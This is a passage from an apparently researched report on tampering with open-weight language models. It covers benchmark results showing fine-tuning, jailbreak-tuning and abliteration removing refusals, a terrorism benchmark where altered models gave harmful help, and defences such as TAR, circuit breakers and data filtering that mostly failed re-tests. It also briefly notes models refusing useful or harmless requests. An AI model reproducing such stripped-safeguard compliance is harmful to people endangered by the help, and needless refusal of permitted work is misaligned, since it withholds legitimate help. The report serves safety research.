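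The cut-off is imprecise because the researchers used only 560 of the exam's questions to save computation. With a sample of that size, a score of 59 percent has a margin of error of about four points either way. When they loosened the limit to 20 percent, harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Part of those two models' apparent resistance therefore came from the stricter limit, which excluded the settings that made them most compliant because those settings also reduced their ability too much.

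MMLU-Pro cannot cover everything a model does, so the researchers compared it with other tests. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10 percent in 28 cases. In 79 to 89 percent of those cases, depending on the test, scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10 percent.

### Results for undefended models

The worst-case score across all attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it was above 0.74 for all 21 models. So for each model, at least one attack made it answer harmful requests fully while still doing nearly as well on the exam as before.

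The choice of attack made little difference. For the undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the average over the malicious attacks was 0.82 to 0.85, only slightly below the worst case. One form of jailbreak-tuning, which exploits the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse, gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples came close, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. The other three malicious fine-tuning attacks averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. Shifting the input numbers had a milder effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but it was the only attack the researchers did not tune, so its result may understate how effective it can be.

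These averages are for attacks that had already been tuned, so they do not measure how well a first attempt would work. Qi and colleagues succeeded on Llama 2 with ten harmful examples, which suggests that a first attempt would often work well.

The smallest models had somewhat lower scores, but this is weak evidence that they resist tampering better. After malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter base version averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often (12 and 10 percent of the time), and the small model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

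### Why Mistral's case differs from Llama's

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 in the worst case afterwards. The worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was almost the same, at 0.88, but tampering undid substantial safety training in Llama, while Mistral's model had much less to undo. The final scores alone therefore don't show how strong each model's original safeguards were.

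The researchers also read ten answers from each of several models. Before tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused three of the ten requests and Mistral-7B-Instruct refused none. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama answered all ten directly, and Mistral answered nine and refused one. Ten answers are too few for precise comparisons, and a direct answer can still be harmless. But the sample is consistent with the scores and with the lack of built-in guardrails in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's first release.

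Mistral's base version scored only 0.31 before tampering, more because its answers were incoherent (four of ten) than because it refused (one of ten). After fine-tuning it replied to all ten requests, so in this case tampering mostly taught the model to answer questions properly.

Someone planning misuse gains less by tampering with Mistral-7B-Instruct than by tampering with Llama, because the original Mistral model already complies with much of what they would ask. Measuring only the change in compliance would make Mistral look more resistant to tampering than Llama, when it started with weaker safeguards.

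### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run, including refusal training. If some of the effect of post-training survived tampering, chat versions should end up less harmful than their base versions. The Qwen3 chat versions did end up less harmful, but the Llama 3 ones ended up more harmful. The table gives the Gemma grader's average scores after malicious tampering.

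| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

With Llama, the cause seems to be the quality of the answers. After tampering, the base and chat versions of the 8-billion-parameter model both refused 10 percent of requests, but the chat version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The gap was wider at 1 billion parameters, where the chat version refused 12 percent of requests and averaged 4.71 for specificity, compared with 20 percent and 4.33 for the base version. The researchers suggest that post-training makes Llama better at following instructions in general, and that this skill survives tampering and improves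 the harmful answers too.

The chat version of Qwen3-4B still refused 15 percent of requests after tampering, compared with 9 percent for the base version, and its answers were a little less specific. Some effect of its post-training may have lasted. But before tampering, even the base version refused four of the ten requests that the researchers checked by hand, possibly because its pretraining text contained refusals. If so, Qwen's base models are poor examples of models with no safety training.

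Both effects are small in the largest models tested. At 8 billion parameters the difference is 0.03 in both families, while changing the grader moved the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.09. For Qwen3-4B, where the gap is widest in Qwen3's favour, the worst case with the main grader was 0.85, compared with 0.89 for its base version. On this evidence, Qwen's post-training offers little defence against tampering.

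### Damage from harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised harmfulness scores, and reduced the models' general ability only slightly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 across the two harmless attacks, compared with 0.85 across the malicious ones. A developer can therefore damage a model's safeguards without training it on harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 in 2023, but deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards do much more damage.

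The figure of 0.35 is also not typical of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers searched for the training settings that gave the most harmful outcome, even when the text was harmless, and a company adapting a model has no reason to do that. But the result shows that a company cannot assume its adapted model is still safe because the training data was harmless, so it has to test the model again.

### Were these "leading" models?

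The 21 open-weight models in the study were not leading models in 2026, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* described them that way. The largest has 8 billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has about a hundred times as many and Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion. The announcement also counted the 21 among the most popular models, which may well be true, since models of this size run on ordinary hardware.

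The 21 models are also less varied than a reader might assume. Eight are base versions, which developers do not normally train to refuse, so the announcement's claim that tampering worked "despite their built-in safeguards" barely applies to them. Five more are hardened variants of one Llama model. The remaining eight are the ordinary chat models that a reader of the announcement would expect: three Llama, four Qwen and one Mistral.

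The researchers also ran a smaller experiment on two larger models, with 30 trials for each attack. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter counterpart 0.83, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. With the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored 0.88 and 0.89. These results gave no sign that size protects a model. If anything, a bigger model may score higher because it writes better answers, the reverse of what happened with the smallest Qwen model.

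Two models and one or two attacks are limited evidence, though, and today's largest open-weight models have far more than 70 billion parameters. Tampering can remove refusals because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, and that explanation gives no reason to expect the largest models to resist it.

### A test built around terrorism

In July, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, presented the pilot of its benchmark in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The pilot tested 27 models on almost 2,500 questions based on the ways terrorists might use AI. Two abliterated models complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. They ranked at the bottom with two Mistral models, while Falcon3, another open-weight family, ranked among the safest with Anthropic's closed Claude. The Mistral models' poor results are consistent with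 Mistral-7B-Instruct's high starting score in TamperBench.

The October edition was much larger. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that the organisation tested 162 models and ranked 134 of them on 627 questions. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* explains that the questions came from wording each of some 200 requests in three ways: with a declared terrorist purpose, as a covert operation and as a request from a supposed safety researcher.

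A model's score out of 100 measures how consistently it refuses, with more weight on more dangerous subjects, so higher is better, unlike with the harmfulness score. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. By that standard, 81 of the 134 models failed. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that another 51 gave some useful advice and that two, both Anthropic models, passed provisionally.

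All 13 altered models failed. The original version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while an abliterated version scored about 3. Tech Against Terrorism told CBS News that people can abliterate the smaller models for free in minutes. Falcon3-7B scored 99, but after testers declared a terrorist purpose, an abliterated copy gave detailed help with setting up a sham charity for a terrorist group.

Meta told CBS News that it puts Llama 3.1 through safety evaluations, including simulated attacks, and that its use policy prohibits harmful uses. The original model's score of 97 supports the first point. Neither point addresses the altered copy's score of 3, because that copy no longer has the refusals Meta tested, and someone intent on misuse can ignore the policy.

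Only two models passed, both Anthropic's, so even 97 was not a pass, and Llama 3.1 must have given at least some useful advice before anyone altered it. Much seems to depend on who the user claims to be. Across the benchmark, models gave a usable answer to just under 2 percent of requests with a declared terrorist purpose and to 16.9 percent of requests from a supposed safety researcher. Lying takes less effort than tampering, but on these figures it fails about five times out of six, whereas the abliterated models in the July pilot complied with nearly everything.

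The two projects used different altered versions of small Llama models, different requests and different methods of removing refusals. The TamperBench researchers fine-tuned each model many times and reported the worst acceptable result, while the score of 3 belongs to a single abliterated version. Both projects found the refusals almost gone, so the result is unlikely to depend on one method or one set of questions. But the scales differ too much to convert one score into the other, so a fall from 97 to 3 does not mean that Llama lost more of its safeguards in one study than in the other.

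### Compliance and competence

In its October report, which CBS News quoted, Tech Against Terrorism acknowledged that its scores show whether a model supplies the requested material, not whether anyone could use it. This qualifies the claim in its July announcement that around a third of responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what a web search easily finds. Uplift is an increase in what a person can do, so measuring it requires comparing how people perform with and without the model. The pilot scored only the models' text, so the July figure is better read as a judgement about how useful the answers looked.

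The harmfulness score also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Answers score higher for being specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Instructions with one fatal error would score as well as correct ones unless the grading model detected the error, and there is little reason to assume that GPT-4o mini would do so in technical fields. An extreme example is the version of Qwen3-8B that fell to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, which the search had picked for its high harmfulness score.

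There is still a case for measuring refusals by themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that developers can test and improve guardrails from one release to the next, while uplift becomes observable only after the guardrails have failed. This argument is persuasive for a closed model, because the provider decides which guardrails its users face. It is weaker for a downloadable model, because the original's score shows how the model will treat ordinary users but almost nothing about how an altered copy will behave. In its July release, Tech Against Terrorism itself warned that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, because the severity of the help a model gives matters more than how often it refuses.

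Testing how many dangerous requests a model refuses does not show how many reasonable requests it also refuses. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because models sometimes refuse useful work, as closed models did when his company was investigating the attack on its servers.

TamperBench's condition on general ability helps separate competent models from merely compliant ones. Across 48 model-attack pairs, changes in harmfulness correlated only weakly with changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy (−0.39), so neither measure can replace the other. But MMLU-Pro is a broad exam and may miss the abilities that matter most for serious harm. Changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. An altered model can therefore stay within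 the 10 percent limit and still be better or worse than the original at that kind of work.

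## Whether safeguards can be made to survive tampering

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make tampering laborious. A safeguard's practical value depends on how much work it adds for the attacker and how much ability the model loses.

Researchers have tried to make refusals, and other restraints trained in after pretraining, persist when somebody alters the weights. These attempts have mostly failed when outsiders tested them. Keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start has worked better, though so far only for some kinds of knowledge and in fairly small models.

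### Resistance within a budget

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard still works after a given amount of tampering, so a claim of resistance means little unless it includes the amount. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare tamper resistance to the rating of a household safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools.

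Let S(M) be a safety score for model M, such as the share of dangerous-biology questions it gets wrong, and let a(M) be the model after attack a. The resistance at budget b is then

$$R(b) = \min_{a:\ \mathrm{cost}(a)\,\le\, b} S(a(M))$$

The formula takes the minimum because an adversary will keep whichever attack worked best. R cannot rise as the budget grows, since a larger budget still allows every attack that a smaller one does. Researchers measure the budget in training steps, tokens of text, computing time or human effort, and a safeguard that looks strong in one of these units may look weak in another.

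Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit on an attack. They exclude adversaries who could pay for a large fraction of the original training run, because those adversaries could train their own unrestricted model. They also note that a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. A measure of resistance therefore has to come with a measure of the model's capability before any attack. Capability after the attack matters too, so *TamperBench* counted only altered models that had kept most of their capability.

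### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then uses the result to adjust the original weights so that the same attack would be less effective. In the main experiments, this cycle ran 750 times.

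With θ for the weights, the training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{retain}\, L_{retain}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and 𝔼 for the average over the kinds of attack used in training. L_TR is large when the attacked copy is unsafe, L_retain is large when the model has lost ordinary ability, and the two λs set how much each counts. The second loss has two parts:

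$$L_{retain}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{LM}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here x is harmless text, L_LM is the usual next-token prediction error, and h is the model's internal activations. The squared term penalises drift from the activations the model had before this training began (θ₀).

Calculating exactly how a fine-tuning run's final weights depend on its starting weights may not be feasible, so TAR treats each simulated attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier work by Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the adversary's prediction error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, but it then fell and stayed low. They did better by training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the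 possible next tokens, which eventually thwarted the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three dangerous subjects. The table compares TAR with RMU, an older unlearning method. It gives percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25. General ability is accuracy on the MMLU exam, leaving out subjects related to the three dangerous ones.

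| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks | General ability, undefended and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

After attacks, TAR kept accuracy near guessing, while RMU's protection failed almost completely, but TAR lowered the model's general ability by 8 to 13 points. The post-attack figures are averages over as many as 26 attacks, and an adversary needs only one that works. TAR's resistance varied against attacks that train a small set of added weights, and the researchers acknowledged that it depended on which attacks were used in training.

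The method was much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. Its score on a test of conversational ability also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Circuit breakers and self-destructing models

Circuit breakers work on activations. As O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance*, the developer trains small sets of added weights at several layers with two goals. Harmless text should produce the same activations as before. Harmful text should produce an activation h′ at right angles to the original activation h, so that

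$$\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|} \approx 0$$

This is meant to stop later layers from using the information in the original activation. Che and colleagues tested this method under the name representation rerouting. It scored highest of their eight unlearning methods, but fine-tuning then restored most of the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working even under fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison of refusals, a Llama model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8 percent of harmful requests after tampering, more than the model without them.

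A self-destructing model is supposed to lose its general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harm. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for an older type of language model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe a newer version called SEAM. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its error on harmless text. A gradient points in the direction that raises the error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM minimises

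$$L_{SD} = \frac{g_h \cdot g_b}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

which is lowest, at −1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An adversary who takes a small training step of size η toward better harmful answers changes the error on harmless text by about −η(g_h · g_b). If the product is negative, that error rises, and the model gets worse at everything else as it becomes more compliant. SEAM also trains the model to predict harmful answers badly and to refuse harmful requests.

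This reasoning only covers an adversary who follows the gradient, so it doesn't apply to abliteration, which instead edits out the direction that refusals depend on.

### Claimed and confirmed resistance

In a 2025 paper, Qi and colleagues re-tested two defences, TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a Llama 2 model with the defence still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same published model, code and data, except that they randomly shuffled the training examples. They ran each attack five times, and in two of the configurations the most harmful result was about the same as for the undefended Llama model.

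The published figures lay within the range of these new runs, so RepNoise's developers had reported a real result, but one that an adversary could overturn by trying again. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of at least one success in n independent runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works only one time in five will therefore succeed within five runs about 67 percent of the time.

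TAR failed in the same way when Qi and colleagues reran some of its developers' attacks. Using different training software, slightly altering the attack or changing the format of the test questions could also make the defences look much weaker. These changes all stayed within the kinds of attack that the developers had said they were defending against. Che and colleagues had found that TAR withstood eight of their nine fine-tuning attacks, so how strong a defence looks evidently depends a lot on how persistently the testers vary the attack.

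One version of the TAR paper, quoted by Qi and colleagues, claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while another version claims hundreds. The attacks that Qi and colleagues reran lasted 1,000 steps. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best. Steps and examples are different units, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples to a batch, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. The gap between claimed and confirmed resistance may therefore be smaller than it looks, though the direct re-tests leave little doubt that it exists.

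TamperBench has since tested many more defences. One of the five hardened Llama models in its main study used TAR, which lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76. The model still answered most harmful requests after tampering, despite a large loss of capability. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that drop, 0.08 came from not giving answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since random guessing scores about 0.10, the model had lost roughly three-quarters of its margin over chance.

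CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, preserved the model's general ability and gave some protection against fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model's harmfulness score averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both models averaged 0.85.

TamperBench also applied seven defences itself to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Four of them, including CRL and Booster, left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended models' score on the two chat models. TAR reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, and tampering still raised those models' average harmfulness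 to at least 0.70.

These defences ran with default settings, and several were designed for weaker attacks, so the results might understate how well they can work. To check this, the researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Tuning Booster lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82, tuned or not.

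Booster might still be useful to a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, since a large upload could contain a few harmful examples. But a person with their own copy of the weights chooses all the training data and has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

### Defences against fine-tuning meet cheaper attacks

TAR and SEAM both assume that the adversary will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues tested them against abliteration and prefilling, neither of which requires training. In prefilling, the user writes the opening words of the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after abliteration, on three public sets of requests.

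| Set of requests | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13, then 85 | 2, then 73 | 5, then 26 |
| AdvBench | 5, then 97 | 0, then 96 | 4, then 62 |
| HarmBench | 7, then 97 | 1, then 93 | 29, then 33 |

SEAM barely slowed the attack. TAR seems to have done better, but its results were unstable. In a later comparison of several defences in the same paper, abliteration got the TAR model to answer 83 percent of the BeaverTails requests, compared with 26 percent in the table. TAR had also reduced the model's MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 47.4 percent. Prefilling alone was much weaker, raising the answer rate by at most 9 percentage points for any of these models.

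The study counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the abliteration worked on it, which overstates how compliant any single edited model would be. Even so, ten variants chosen in advance using separate requests achieved 85 percent of the full effect on average. Abliteration also did little damage to the SEAM model, whose MMLU score fell from 63.0 to 61.5 percent, so the self-destruction that SEAM was built to trigger did not happen.

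*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also from 2026, reached a similar result with three other models: one with a self-destructive safeguard, one from a project that built safety into pretraining, and the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B. Combining prefilling with a malicious system prompt substantially raised the rate of harmful answers, as did suppressing refusals in the activations. The study recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before releasing a model.

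Kuo and colleagues propose their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which works like TAR but simulates a different attack. During training, ART abliterates a copy of the model, measures how well the copy predicts harmful answers, and adjusts the original model's weights so that abliterated copies predict them less well. On Google's small Gemma-3-1B, ART reduced the share of harmful requests answered after abliteration from 93 to 49 percent. It also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from zero to 11 percent.

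On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered compliance after abliteration from 99 to 65 percent but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave 67 percent after abliteration and 43 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 76.6 percent after fine-tuning for the undefended model. This is some progress, but a model that answers two-thirds of harmful requests after an edit that takes little compute is not well protected. These results also come from the developers' own tests, and similar results for TAR and RepNoise did not hold up. ReFAT, one of the hardened models in TamperBench, had also been trained against simulated removal of its refusals, and fine-tuning still defeated its safeguards.

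All of these defences leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights and are meant to block attacks that recover it. A developer has to anticipate every attack, and each new defence has tended to block only the attacks it was trained against.

### Deep Ignorance

If data filtering works, it avoids this problem, because the weights contain no hidden knowledge to recover and an adversary has to supply what is missing. Filtering also protects the base version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

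O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered data for one model, and for the others they replaced documents related to biological weapons with an equal amount of other text.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 percent of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier trained to tell sensitive biology from ordinary biology then decided which of the rest to keep. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors and used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train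 the model.

For most of the training data, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents. This was deliberately heavy-handed and must have removed many harmless documents too. The two filtered versions differed only in the last 50 billion tokens. There, the strong filter again removed everything the blocklist caught (9.4 percent), while the weak filter used the classifier to keep harmless documents and removed 5.0 percent.

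WMDP-Bio, the test that Che and colleagues used, can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer.

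The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breakers suppressed the answers slightly better. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on MMLU or on three tests of common sense and reading. TAR had lowered Llama's general accuracy by about 10 points, so filtering has a large advantage here, even if a broad exam might miss some effects of deleting one document in twelve.

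They then fine-tuned the models on sensitive biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring back the missing knowledge. The one attack that worked surprisingly well altered the models' activations and raised their scores on the multiple-choice questions. Because it failed on the harder version, the researchers suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than biology.

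O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the training text is the more likely obstacle, since producing the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be even harder to assemble. The argument is reasonable, but Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear whether the need to obtain data would hinder adversaries. One well-funded group could also do the work once and publish the result for everyone else.

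The study has other limits. Its models were less capable than other open-weight models of their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. The tests covered factual knowledge in a single field, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. As with most of these defences, the people who built this one also chose the attacks used to test it.

### When the answer is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the summary was included. An adversary could therefore get around the filter by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

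The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may add little in such cases. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the material is to find and understand. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than other people at searching the web in their field, and suggest that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would still be worse, even with a search engine, than one that has it. To their knowledge, nobody had directly tested this in large models.

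Models with circuit breakers resisted answering even when the prompt included the summary. Combining circuit breakers with filtering also improved resistance to some prompts and to attacks on activations. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summary attached, because fine-tuning removed the circuit breakers and the prompt supplied the information that had been filtered out.

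O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, using papers that another language model had rewritten to contain errors. They expected this to add to the effect of filtering, but it slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

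### Which abilities filtering can keep out

Filtering has worked less well for behaviour than for knowledge. Two research groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested one group's models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better either. Their explanation is that being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise information, whereas knowledge of a particular virus comes from a few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also failed for some niche scientific topics.

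Filtering may fail even for broad domains. Casper and colleagues report that the researchers who ran OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss found an implementation of filtering ineffective. It's difficult to say why this result differs from that of Deep Ignorance. Success may depend on details of the filter, and developers' documentation often omits how much data they removed or how much computation they spent on filtering. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none of them had given precise details. Another possible explanation is that bigger models learn more from whatever a filter misses, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

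Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. For example, a document that explains a software flaw can be used to repair it or exploit it. Removing all such documents would make the model worse at defensive work. Finding flaws also depends on general programming skill, which developers are unlikely to give up. Dangerous material is easier to separate out in biology, although even there O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed far more than the dangerous material.

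In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so deleting the whole document also discards useful text. Token-level filtering could help in fields where good and bad material are mixed on the same page, but it can't separate the harmful and harmless uses of the same sentence.

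### Suppression during pretraining, and the question of scale

Filtering tells a model nothing about how to treat a subject; it only withholds examples. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether the removed documents could serve as a second line of defence. Their models trained on filtered text as usual, but every 50 steps the program took one step in the wrong direction on some of the documents that the filter had removed:

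$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_F)$$

D_F is the set of removed documents, L is the error in predicting them, η is the normal step size, and c is the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to reduce the error, but this step adds it, which makes the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. The actual training used a more complicated update rule than this formula shows.

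They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model had to be fine-tuned on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token-level filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
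|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning. Applying RMU after pretraining made much less difference at every model size, which is consistent with its poor results elsewhere. General ability fell only slightly, but the models also got somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. They used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

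Although 2.09 million tokens is about twenty times the 100,000 that were enough with filtering alone, it is still a small amount. By Glarou and Jaggi's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model learned from around 20 billion tokens, and 2.09 million is about a hundredth of one percent of that. The 100,000 figure is not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. A model can become better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. The figures in the table are therefore useful for comparing defences with one another, but they are little guide to how long a filter would hold against someone who needs correct answers.

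It is also unclear how the effects of filtering change as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance in the unwanted field more in larger models. That result applies to models before any tampering. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the amount of fine-tuning needed to overcome document filtering did not rise with model size and may have fallen slightly.

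The protein study examines the same question for models of biological sequences, whose developers already rely on filtering the training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. According to the study, nobody had tested how well filtering resists tampering in such models or how that resistance changes with model size.

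The language models in both 2026 studies are smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in Deep Ignorance, so neither study replicates that work at larger scale. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model is about a thousandth the size of Mistral Large 4. The advantage of suppression over filtering grew from 3-fold to 20-fold across their four models, and it could keep growing or level off long before that size. Developers also can't add filtering or suppression to a model they have already trained. They would have to commit to either method before an expensive training run and might learn only at the end whether it had worked.

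## What a model can do once its safeguards are gone

Anyone who has a model's weights can usually remove its refusals. The danger of the altered copy then depends on how capable it is in a field such as biology or hacking, and on how much it helps the person using it. Most of the published evidence concerns capability because that is much easier to test.

### Worst-case capability and uplift

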